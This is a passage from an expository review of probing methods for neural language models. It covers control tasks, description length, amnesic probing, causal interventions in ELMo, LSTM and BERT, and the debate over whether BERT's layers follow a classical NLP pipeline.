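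Voita and Titov used the real and random tags from Hewitt and Liang's study and the probe with two hidden layers. The last two columns give the length of the variational code, in thousands of bits, for about 950,000 words.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
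| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags take 64% more bits to encode because the probe needs much more complicated weights to store them. Training with the variational code also removes units the probe doesn't need. When the probe was trained on layer 1, its last two layers kept 55 and 35 units for real tags, and 272 and 260 for random tags.

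Encoding the real tags takes 0.09 bits per word with layer 1 and 0.11 with layer 2, about a fifth more. The online code gives nearly the same ratio. Layer 1 also had the shorter code in all ten versions of the probe that Voita and Titov tried, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. Accuracy was less reliable. Starting from one set of random weights, the probe scored 97.48% with layer 1 and 97.31% with layer 2, and from another it scored 97.38% and 97.48%. With a powerful probe, which layer seems better at POS tagging can therefore depend on the random starting weights.

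Layer 1 still has an advantage on POS tags under this measure, but Hewitt and Liang's objection still applies. The random tags take far fewer bits to encode with layer 1 than with layer 2, which confirms that words are easier to recognise from layer 1. Some of the bits that layer 1 saves on real tags may also come from this easier word recognition.

Which layer has the shortest code also depends on the number of labelled examples. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) repeated the ELMo experiment with different amounts of data. With 461 labelled examples, layer 0 had the shortest code. With about 475,000, layer 1 had the shortest and layer 0 the longest. A probe learns easily from layer 0's context-free vectors at first, but more data soon stops improving its predictions.

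Whitney and colleagues suggest fixing the target instead of the amount of data. If $L(n)$ is the average loss of a probe trained on $n$ examples and $\varepsilon$ is an acceptable loss, one can count the examples needed to reach it, or add up the excess loss on the way there:

$$n_\varepsilon=\min\{n: L(n)\le\varepsilon\},\qquad \mathrm{SDL}=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\max\big(0,\,L(n)-\varepsilon\big)$$

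The second measure is called surplus description length. With a target of $\varepsilon=0.1$, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 90% for the correct tag, the probe needed about 238,000 examples on layer 1 and 475,000 on layer 2. The surplus was 2,765 for layer 1 and 7,070 for layer 2. On layer 0, the probe never reached the target with the available data. Both measures rank the layers for POS in the same order as description length on the full dataset, and the ranking no longer depends on how much data the researcher uses.

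### Counting only what the word lacks

Conditional probing addresses the problem of word identity directly by always giving the probe the layer-0 vector $\mathbf{b}$ as well. Hewitt and colleagues also used the method to answer Pimentel and colleagues' argument. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the original, because mutual information is defined with no limit on the work allowed to break the code, but the encrypted version is less useful to a reader. Similarly, an encoder can be useful by making a property easier to find, even though it adds no information to the sentence.

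They therefore limit the calculation to a chosen family of probes $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear classifiers:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z\mid\mathbf{h})=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f(z\mid\mathbf{h})\big]$$

This is the lowest average cost that any probe in the family can reach. What a layer adds to the word is then:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(\mathbf{h}\to Z\mid\mathbf{b})=H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z\mid\mathbf{b})-H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z\mid\mathbf{b},\mathbf{h})$$

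If $\mathcal{V}$ contained every possible function, the result would be ordinary mutual information, and layers 1 and 2 would tie again. The choice of family is therefore a hypothesis about how the encoder stores a property. For example, the structural probe tests whether squared distances represent a syntax tree.

Conditioning on the word halves layer 1's lead over layer 2 on POS tags but leaves most of its lead on dependency labels, so Hewitt and Liang's suspicion was partly right. Layer 1 also adds slightly more information than layer 2 about names (0.25 against 0.24 bits) and more about sentiment (0.17 against 0.13). The sentiment result matters because sentiment depends more on meaning than on syntax. However, the probe used an average of all the word vectors, which may favour a layer that preserves individual words such as "awful".

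Hewitt and colleagues found a larger effect in RoBERTa, where part-of-speech information had seemed to fade in the upper layers. When the probe also received the word's input vector, the contribution of context stayed high through much later layers, while the information that the word alone could supply had faded. For names and sentiment, adding the input vector did not change how the layers compared.

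### Which differences between ELMo's layers remain?

Voita and Titov also measured description length on seven of the edge-probing tasks, which cover more than POS and dependencies. The table gives the description length of the labels in thousands of bits, and lower is better.

| Task | Variational, layer 1 | Variational, layer 2 | Online, layer 1 | Online, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POS | 209 | 252 | 192 | 216 |
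| Constituents | 603 | 719 | 570 | 680 |
| Dependencies | 80 | 94 | 74 | 82 |
| Semantic roles | 228 | 272 | 212 | 245 |
| Coreference | 50.3 | 56.8 | 51 | 55 |
| Entities | 27 | 30 | 27 | 26 |
| Relations | 8.0 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 8.6 |

With the variational code, layer 2 has a longer codelength than layer 1 on all seven tasks, by 18 to 21% on the first four and by at most 13% on the other three. With the online code, layer 2 has a slightly shorter codelength for entities and relations, where its accuracy is also higher (77.0% against 75.2% on relations). Voita and Titov write that layer 2 is worse on every task, but this is true only of the variational code.

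Description length and conditional probing therefore still support the claim that syntax is easier to extract from ELMo's first layer, though the margin for POS is smaller than accuracy had suggested. They do not support the general claim that meaning is easier to extract from the second layer, only the weaker claim that layer 2's disadvantage is smallest on coreference, entities and relations. Semantic roles look more like the syntactic tasks, perhaps because the core roles correspond closely to subjects and objects.

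Coreference is the least certain case. Under the variational code, the labels have a longer codelength with ELMo's trained layer 2 (56.8) than with a random-weight version (54.3), which would mean training made coreference harder to extract. Under the online code, the trained layer is clearly better, with a codelength of 55 against 65. Voita and Titov emphasise that their two methods agree, which is mostly true, but the methods disagree on whether training helped with coreference.

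The worry about powerful probes doesn't apply to layer 2's lead on word senses, because that test trained no classifier.

### Choosing a probe

These measures replace one arbitrary choice with another. The researcher has to pick a control task, a family of probes, a target loss or, for the variational code, the distribution $\alpha$ of likely weights. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, point out that one can always choose $\alpha$ to favour a particular probe. They recommend training many probes and plotting accuracy against complexity. The useful probes are those for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. For a linear probe with weight matrix $\mathbf{W}$, one of their measures of complexity is the sum of its singular values:

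$$\lVert\mathbf{W}\rVert_*=\sum_i\sigma_i(\mathbf{W})$$

Another measure, which also works for probes with hidden layers, is how well the probe can fit its training data when the labels are shuffled.

Neither extreme gave sensible results. Among the simplest probes, the best vectors for POS were ones that only identify each word, with no training on text. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, such vectors and fastText beat BERT at every level of complexity by the first measure. Pimentel and colleagues blame the task, since looking up each word's tag in the training data is enough for 86% accuracy in English. When they asked the probe to predict a whole dependency tree instead, the area under the curve in English was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText, and BERT also led in three of the other four languages. They advise using harder tasks, which fits the ELMo results, where the two layers differ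 far more clearly on links than on POS tags.

Control tasks remained a standard check in 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying neural networks, presents selectivity in its original form and adds that a low value is inconclusive because it doesn't show what the probe used. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracked selectivity during the training of two Pythia models. Accuracy on the control tasks hardly changed, so for many properties selectivity rose and fell with the ordinary score. For the length of dependency links and a word's depth in the tree, selectivity was negative but rose steadily, so changes in selectivity can be informative even when its sign is not. The control matters most when words are easier to recognise from some of the compared vectors than from others, as is the case with ELMo's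 layers.

Recent studies also adapt their controls to the particular shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed models at successive points in their written reasoning, where the position alone might reveal the answer. One control gave all vectors from the same position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among vectors from the same position, and all 50 main probes beat this control. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model saw test questions during training, compares its probe with random labels and with the best classifier that uses only surface differences between the two sets of questions. By contrast, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that control tasks don't suit its study of how models count letters, because a probe could not get the right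 label there just by memorising words.

A control task helps to judge a high score, but a low score may only reflect the limits of the probe. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) calculates when a linear probe would have been able to detect a property, and so when a low score is informative. None of the early ELMo studies included such a calculation, which is one reason to be careful with their weakest results, such as those on Winograd pronouns.

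The debate over complexity has spread from probing to tests of whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. In these tests, researchers change the network's internal vectors and check whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. This requires a map between the vectors and the steps of the algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that with no limit on the map's complexity, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm. In one experiment, they obtained a perfect match from language models with random weights. Trained models could reach a perfect match with simpler maps, and the maps became simpler as training progressed.

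## Does the model use what a probe can read?

A vector can contain information that the model doesn't use to make predictions. Suppose an LSTM's memory records that the subject of a sentence is plural. The model may use this to choose "are" over "is", or the number may be stored with the noun but have no effect on the output. A probe would score the same in both cases, however carefully the researcher controls its complexity. To tell the cases apart, researchers change the information inside the network and check whether the word predictions change.

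### Correcting an LSTM in mid-sentence

The model most similar to ELMo in these experiments is the English LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had tested on agreement. It has two layers of 650 units and predicts the next word. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained probes on its internal states to predict whether the main verb would be singular or plural. The probe on the upper layer's memory was right 91% of the time when the model went on to give the correct verb form the higher probability, and 65% of the time when the model favored the wrong form. For the lower layer's memory, the figures were 76% and 58%.

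When a misleading noun came three words after the subject, separate probes for each word position were less accurate on sentences where the model would later make an error. This gap was present from the subject onwards, before the misleading noun had appeared, so the model had apparently often stored the number badly from the start. After the misleading noun, the probes' accuracy on these sentences fell below chance.

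Giulianelli and colleagues therefore intervened at the subject. They stopped the LSTM there, let the probes predict the verb's number, and measured the error $E$ between this prediction and the correct answer. They then moved each state $\mathbf{h}$ a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and let the model read on:

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}-\eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial \mathbf{h}},\qquad \eta=0.5$$

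After the change, accuracy on agreement rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense versions. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 ...", the model had slightly preferred "suggest" but now preferred "suggests". The scores of the words in between barely changed.

The gains amount to only three of the 41 original sentences and eighteen of the 369 nonsense ones. The researchers also supplied the correct answer, so they hadn't built a better language model. But a random disturbance wouldn't be expected to push verbs towards the right form, so the result is good evidence that the model uses the directions the probes found. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) sets three conditions for saying that a model represents a feature: a probe can predict it, removing it harms performance, and correcting it improves performance. This experiment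 meets the last condition, which few probing studies test.

### Two units that carry number

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) set each of the same LSTM's 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and tested agreement on generated sentences, with 600 for each combination of structure and number. Only two units had an exceptional effect. A dash in the table means a loss of less than 10%.

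| Test sentences | Intact | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Unit 776 matters only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. Without the relevant unit, the model performs little better than chance when a noun of the other number comes between the subject and the verb, but it still handles short sentences well.

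Other units track the subject's number over short distances. A linear classifier could read the number from the rest of the network for a few words, but it was consistently wrong once a second noun arrived, because these units had switched to the new noun's number. Lakretz and colleagues found ten of these short-range units, and removing all ten harmed agreement in the easy sentences more than removing ten random units did. A probe trained at the subject would find number in both kinds of unit, although only the two long-range units can carry it past another noun.

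The researchers also found that unit 1150 helps the model keep this information. The unit becomes active at the subject and stays active until the subject's verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes in between, and then its activity drops abruptly. It has unusually strong connections to the two number units. While it is active, it pushes their gate for retaining old memory towards 1 and their gate for admitting new content towards 0, so they keep the subject's number and later nouns don't overwrite it. Removing all the units that track syntactic depth, including this one, also reduced accuracy in most of the sentences with an intervening noun.

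All these units are in the second layer, where Giulianelli and colleagues' probes also worked better. This is the opposite of what ELMo's probe scores would suggest, since they favour layer 1 for syntax. The output layer receives input only from the top layer, so any information that decides the form of the next verb has to reach that layer, even if a probe can read it more easily from a lower one.

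### Properties the training task can't use

Grammatical number is useful for predicting verbs. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) asked whether an encoder also retains properties that are useless for its training task. They trained encoders to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From a standard dataset, they kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the decision. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on an equally large random sample with mixed tenses.

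A probe distinguished past from present about equally well whether the encoder's training sentences were meant to be all past tense or mixed. For an LSTM encoder that averages its word vectors, accuracy was 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training, against 50% for guessing. Probes for subject number and object number gave similar results. The tense labels came from an automatic procedure that is right about 89% of the time, so the past-tense training set probably included some present-tense sentences, but hardly enough to explain scores this close.

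Much of the information came from the GloVe vectors at the input. When the researchers started from random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, which was still above chance and nearly the same for both kinds of training. They also built an artificial task in which the network had to decide whether two strings begin with the same letter, "a" or "b". They inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this irrelevant information and did the task equally well.

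The experiments show that a good probe score isn't evidence that a model uses the property. They don't rule out that ELMo uses tense and number, because ELMo, unlike these encoders, is trained to predict words, and both properties help with that.

### Erasing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly in the 12-layer BERT. If BERT uses part of speech to predict words, it should predict them less well once that information is gone. Their procedure has five steps:

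1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from BERT's vectors.
2. Remove from every vector its component along the directions that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered vectors, because other directions may carry the same information, and remove its directions too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does at most one point better than always choosing the most common label.
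5. Pass the altered vectors to BERT's output layer and measure how often it still predicts the right word.

For a single direction $\mathbf{w}$, the removal in step 2 is:

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}-\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}}{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{w}}\,\mathbf{w}$$

Afterwards $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}'=0$ for every word, so this direction no longer distinguishes any of them.

Because any large change to the vectors might harm the predictions, Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. They counted a property as used only if removing it did more damage than removing the random directions. The table gives results for the last layer when BERT can see the word it has to predict. In this setting, BERT gets 94% of words right before any removal.

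| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Words right after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| POS, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| POS, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
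| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are a clear example of information that a probe can read but BERT does not use. A probe can predict from the vector of "sofa" whether a phrase ends there, far more accurately than chance, yet removing this information slightly raises BERT's accuracy.

Whether BERT uses phrase boundaries depends on the layer and the input, however. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word BERT had to predict, as in its training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for the random control. Removing it from the middle layers had the largest effect. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the top ones.

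Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the damage from removal, with an absolute rank correlation of about 0.09. This is partly because raw accuracy depends on how common each label is. Names score highest mainly because most words aren't names, so a probe can get 86% by labeling every word as not a name. Subtracting the share of the most common label from each probe score raises the rank correlation with the damage to 0.77. That isn't strong evidence for probing either, because there are only six properties, and removal deleted more directions for those with more labels. The phrase boundary results are better evidence than the correlation that a model may not use what a probe can read.

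Agarwal and colleagues compared models and found one significant correlation between syntax probe results and grammatical performance, on sentences with words such as "herself" that must agree with an earlier noun. But a control probe trained to recover distances between GloVe vectors also predicted performance on some of these sentences, so even a strong correlation wouldn't show that a model uses syntax.

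Removal also shows which predictions depend on a property. With the word hidden, removing the 12 POS tags lowered BERT's accuracy on determiners from 82% to 17% and on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". The layer where a probe reads a property best isn't necessarily the one where the model depends on it most. Removing POS did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although a probe could read POS accurately only near the top.

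### Too much removed, or too little

Removing 738 of the 768 possible directions leaves hardly anything of the vector, and for dependency labels the random control is almost as destructive as the removal itself. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments and added two gentler methods in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average vector for that label and the average for all other words. LEACE provably removes everything a linear classifier could use, with less distortion. The numbers in brackets are for the random control.

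| Words right after removing | Original method | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| POS, 45 tags | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| POS, 12 tags | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

In two of the three repeats of the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal, so those results don't show whether BERT uses the properties. With the gentler methods, targeted removal did more damage every time, so BERT does use them. But most of the collapse in the 2020 figures was collateral damage. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't repeat the test on phrase boundaries, but removing those had done no damage in the original test, so collateral damage can't explain that result.

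Even a precise method for removing "part of speech" may also remove features that correlate with it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) constructed a setting that made it as easy as possible for a probe to learn only the intended property, and the probe still gave weight to other features.

The opposite problem is that a linear method leaves non-linear traces. Elazar and colleagues saw signs of this when they removed POS information from one of BERT's first seven layers and let the later layers run as usual. Probes on those later layers did only 6 to 13 points worse than normal, so BERT had largely recovered what a linear classifier could no longer find. For phrase boundaries, this means that BERT doesn't need the linear trace in its last layer but could still be using the information in another form.

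Replacing a property avoids some of the damage that deleting it causes. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) altered BERT's vectors to indicate that a word was inside a relative clause when it was outside, or the reverse. The predicted verbs changed as English grammar would require. Whether a model uses a property can also depend on its later training. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which changing the syntactic reading in BERT's vectors changed its word predictions, but a BERT further trained to answer questions didn't respond in the same way.

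### Causal tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly change one component and compare the effect with what grammar predicts. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, examined four attention heads (parallel attention calculations) in the small GPT-2 that reliably connect a verb to its subject. In "The woman by the window is ...", they forced these heads to attend only to "window", and compared the probability of "amused", which suits the woman, with that of "dusty", which suits the window. If $p$ is the share that goes to "amused" out of the two, the preference for the true subject is:

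$$\sigma=\frac{p-p_{\text{window}}}{p_{\text{woman}}-p_{\text{window}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{woman}}$ and $p_{\text{window}}$ are the shares after "The woman is" and "The window is". The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so GPT-2 still favoured the woman. The effect wasn't reliably larger than for four random heads on this measure, but it was on a measure based on all possible next words. Timkey and Linzen suggest that the model has the same information elsewhere. A weak effect from removing one component therefore doesn't show that the information is unimportant.

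Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In pairs such as "The dogs in the park" and "The dog in the park", they replaced a feature's value in one sentence with its value in the other and measured how far the preference for singular verbs moved toward its level in the other sentence. In sentences with a relative clause, giving the strongest input feature its value from the singular sentence moved the preference 64% of the way in Pythia-70M, 56% in Gemma-2-2b and 46% in Llama-3.1-8b. Nearly all the number features they found at the input mark the plural, so the singular seems to be the models' default.

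Pythia also has features that mark plural nouns but don't affect the verb, another case of information that is present but unused. Artificially raising one feature reliably produced plural verbs, but in ordinary sentences its value didn't follow the distant subject, so the model wasn't using it for that agreement. Because an intervention can make a feature influence a prediction it normally doesn't affect, Solinsky and Pakhomov also check how a feature behaves without intervention.

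*Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) reports on a 2025 study that tested how general these features are in Pythia-6.9B. The study used seven constructions in which a phrase is separated from its usual place, as "what" is in "What did she buy?". Information taken from one construction could influence predictions in another, which suggests that the model uses something the constructions share. The effect was stronger when the subjects of the two sentences were both animate or both inanimate, so the shared information isn't purely syntactic.

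### No such test on ELMo

Nobody appears to have removed or altered a linguistic property inside ELMo and measured the effect on its word predictions. The closest experiment is in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020), which joined ELMo's three layers into one vector of 3,072 numbers and ranked them by importance to a linear part-of-speech probe. When all but the top 20% were set to zero, the probe's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 83.0%. When a random 20% were kept instead, it fell to 30.8%. A retrained probe reached 96.2% with only 368 of the numbers. The experiment changed only the probe's input, so it shows which numbers the probe relies on but doesn't test how ELMo predicts words.

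Whether ELMo itself uses a property matters little to the systems that take its vectors as input, because they learn to extract whatever helps them. It does matter for the claim that ELMo predicts words by means of the grammar it has learned. ELMo's forward half resembles the LSTM in the agreement experiments, so it very probably uses the subject's number to predict verbs. No comparable evidence from an LSTM exists for constituents, semantic roles or word senses. It is also unknown whether layer 1's advantage in syntax affects ELMo's predictions. One could test this by removing a property from layer 1, recomputing layer 2, and comparing the rise in perplexity with the rise caused by an equally large random change.

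## Has the order of layers held up in later models?

ELMo has only two contextual layers, too few to show whether many tasks follow one another in a fixed order. BERT has up to 24. Older language software often worked as a pipeline in which one program tagged parts of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later programs identified names, semantic roles and coreference. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick used BERT's greater depth to test whether information about these tasks appears in its layers in the same order.

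### Two measures of depth

They ran the eight edge-probing tasks on BERT and calculated two numbers for each task. The first comes from the scalar mix, in which the probe learns a weight $s^{(\ell)}$ for each layer $\ell$. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

$$E_s=\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\ell\, s^{(\ell)}$$

The second number depends on how much each layer adds. For every layer, the researchers trained a separate probe on a mix of that layer and all the layers below it. The gain at layer $\ell$ is the improvement over the probe that stops one layer earlier, and the expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

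$$\Delta^{(\ell)}=\text{score}^{(\ell)}-\text{score}^{(\ell-1)},\qquad E_\Delta=\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

Take an invented encoder with four contextual layers:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the scalar mix | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| F1 with all layers up to this one | 80 | 88 | 90 | 91 | 91 |
| Gain | – | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

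The centre of gravity is 0.1 + 0.4 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.5. The expected layer is (8 + 4 + 3) / 11, or about 1.4. The measures differ because layer 1 is enough for most of the cases that need context, while layer 3 holds the information in the form most useful to the probe. The expected layer counts only gains above layer 0, so cases that can be solved from the word alone don't affect it.

### The order in BERT

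On average, part-of-speech tags came earliest, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The position of names in this order is less clear. The paper's abstract lists them after parsing, but their expected layer is low, because many names need little context. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim, 2020) puts names before dependencies when summarising the same results.

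Relations and proto-roles could hardly be localised to particular layers. Their weights in the scalar mix were nearly equal across layers, and their scores kept improving through almost the whole network. Syntactic tasks were concentrated in fewer layers. Tenney, Das and Pavlick leave open whether BERT represents the more semantic properties poorly or whether they are just harder to localise.

For many tasks, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7 of the 24-layer BERT, while the largest weights were in layers 9 to 20. The researchers attribute the early gains to easy cases, which a probe can classify from shallow statistics, and say that only difficult cases need the deeper layers. The 12-layer BERT showed the same general order, with each task at about the same relative depth, so a layer number is hard to interpret without the total number of layers.

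Individual sentences don't always follow the average order. One example contains the words "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", where "Toronto" is a sports team. According to the poster for *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, by layer 2 or 3 the probes had identified Toronto as the one being "smoked", but they changed its type from a place to an organisation only in layers 3 to 7. The semantic role came before the type of name, and the researchers suggest that it led to the correction.

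In the other example, "china today" is the name of a television network. The probes first labelled "today" as a common noun and a date. The part of speech changed in layers 3 to 5 and the type of name in layers 4 to 5, and the correct semantic role became a candidate in layers 6 to 9. These changes follow the usual order, but they correct labels that had seemed settled in lower layers. The researchers had looked for ambiguous sentences, so the examples can't show how common such corrections are. Each layer also has its own probe, so a new label means that a probe can read something different at that depth, not necessarily that BERT has revised an earlier analysis.

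### Later, or only more spread out?

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested the order by numbering the eight tasks by their place in the pipeline and correlating these numbers with both measures. The correlation was 0.93 for the expected layer but only 0.32 for the centre of gravity, which could easily be due to chance with eight tasks. The original paper had reported a consistent trend in both measures.

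Part of the disagreement comes from how the measures work. If a probe gives equal weight to layers 0 to 24, the centre of gravity is 12, the middle layer. Relations and proto-roles have nearly equal weights, so their centres of gravity are near the middle however semantic the tasks are. Their expected layers, however, tend to be higher. Equal gains at all 24 layers would give an expected layer of 12.5, well above that of a task with most of its gains near the bottom. A high expected layer can therefore mean either that the information appears late or that it builds up gradually.

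The gains point to the second explanation. The largest gain came in the first four layers for every task, and in layer 1 for six of the eight. Niu and colleagues also measured how steadily the gains shrink with depth, using a rank correlation that would be 1 if each layer added less than the one below it. The correlation was 0.66 for part-of-speech tags, 0.43 for coreference and 0.26 for relations. It was positive for all eight tasks, so overall none gained more in the upper layers than in the lower ones. These figures are approximate because Niu and colleagues had to take the ranks from unlabelled charts.

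A weaker form of the order still holds, because the tasks at the end of the pipeline do have flatter gains. But Niu and colleagues argue that the data fit equally well with the view that all kinds of information run in parallel through the layers, with semantic information spread more evenly. Difficulty could also produce the same pattern, because a task with many easy cases gains most of its accuracy as soon as a little context is available, whether it concerns syntax or meaning. In their analysis, a task's difficulty and the spread of its gains were strongly correlated, at about 0.88 in absolute value.

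They also reanalysed a study by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, which had placed surface information at the bottom of the 12-layer BERT, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. That study used ten tasks about whole sentences. The best layers were:

| Level | Task | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Sentence length | 3 |
| Surface | Which word the sentence contains | 4 |
| Syntax | Depth of the syntax tree | 6 |
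| Syntax | Top constituents | 7 |
| Syntax | Whether two neighbouring words were swapped | 9 |
| Meaning | Number of the subject | 6 |
| Meaning | Number of the object | 7 |
| Meaning | Tense | 9 |
| Meaning | Whether two joined clauses were swapped | 9 |
| Meaning | Whether a word was replaced by an odd one | 12 |

Only the surface tasks are clearly separated from the others by their best layer. The rank correlation between level and best layer is 0.60 for all ten tasks, but 0.27 without the two surface tasks. Tense and number are arguably grammar rather than meaning, as Niu and colleagues agree, so the levels for grammar and meaning were never clearly distinct. Small differences in score can also decide which layer counts as best. For tense, layers 6 and 11 differ by only 0.3 points.

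To test this more thoroughly, they built a probe called GridLoc, which learns separate layer weights for each sentence and for each word position. They trained it from 20 random starting points and recorded it after each of 30 passes through the data. The correlation was 0.50 when the surface tasks were included and 0.13 when they were left out. The most useful layer also varied between sentences. For swapped words, its standard deviation was 2.2 layers with one random start and 0.8 with another. The probe's choice of words was much more stable; to detect tense, for example, it relied on the verb or its ending at nearly every layer.

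The exception was tree depth, where the probe relied on prepositions at layer 3.2 on average and on nouns at layer 7.3. That gap of about four layers is a third of BERT's depth, so a task's average position can hide considerable variation within the task.

### How far apart the words are

Distance between words can also produce an apparent order. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) repeated the cumulative test on the 12-layer BERT with all eight tasks except part-of-speech tagging. They confirmed the original measurements, then grouped the test examples by context length, the distance between the first and last words the probe has to label. For coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations, the expected layer rose when they included examples with longer contexts.

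This can reverse the order of two tasks. At every distance they examined, dependencies had a lower expected layer than names. But names are usually short, while a dependency can link distant words. The invented figures below show how the averages can then point the other way, if context adds equally to short and long examples:

| Task | Short examples | Long examples | Overall expected layer |
|---|---|---|---|
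| Names | Layer 4 (90% of examples) | Layer 7 (10%) | 4.3 |
| Dependencies | Layer 3 (30% of examples) | Layer 6 (70%) | 5.1 |

Dependencies are one layer lower in both columns but higher overall. The same effect might explain why names seemed to come before dependencies in the original BERT results.

Slobodkin and colleagues next compared pairs of tasks after giving both the same mix of distances. In one pair, this removed 86% of the difference in expected layer, or 0.73 layers. In another, the difference became more than 50 times as large. By varying the distances freely, they could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks. In one ranking, relations came before names and coreference before proto-roles.

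Seven tasks can be ranked in 5,040 ways, so 196 rankings are only about 4% of the possibilities. Distance can rearrange tasks with similar expected layers, but some pairs must keep their order whatever the distances. The result shows that researchers can't attribute the order in BERT to syntax and meaning without comparing examples of similar length, though it doesn't show that the order comes entirely from distance. The same doubt applies to the 2018 networks.

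### Other languages and other BERTs

de Vries and colleagues tested whether the order depends on English. They probed BERTje, a Dutch BERT, and multilingual BERT, which learned from Wikipedia in 104 languages. Both have 12 layers. The tasks were part-of-speech tagging, dependency labels, names and coreference, all in Dutch. They trained probes on single layers as well as on cumulative mixes.

The order was roughly the same as in English. The weights usually peaked between layers 5 and 9, earlier in multilingual BERT than in BERTje, and fell towards the top. News and encyclopedia texts gave similar curves for tags and for dependencies, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on one dataset. For some tasks, though, there was little room for improvement. Accuracy on names varied by only 1.2 points across the layers, from 97.9% to 99.1%, so the location for names is much less certain than the one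 for coreference, where accuracy ranged from 63.0% to 72.9%.

They then looked more closely at part-of-speech tags. For 85% of the test words, all 26 probes (13 layers in each of the two models) gave the right tag. The remaining 1,720 words showed that different tags behave differently:

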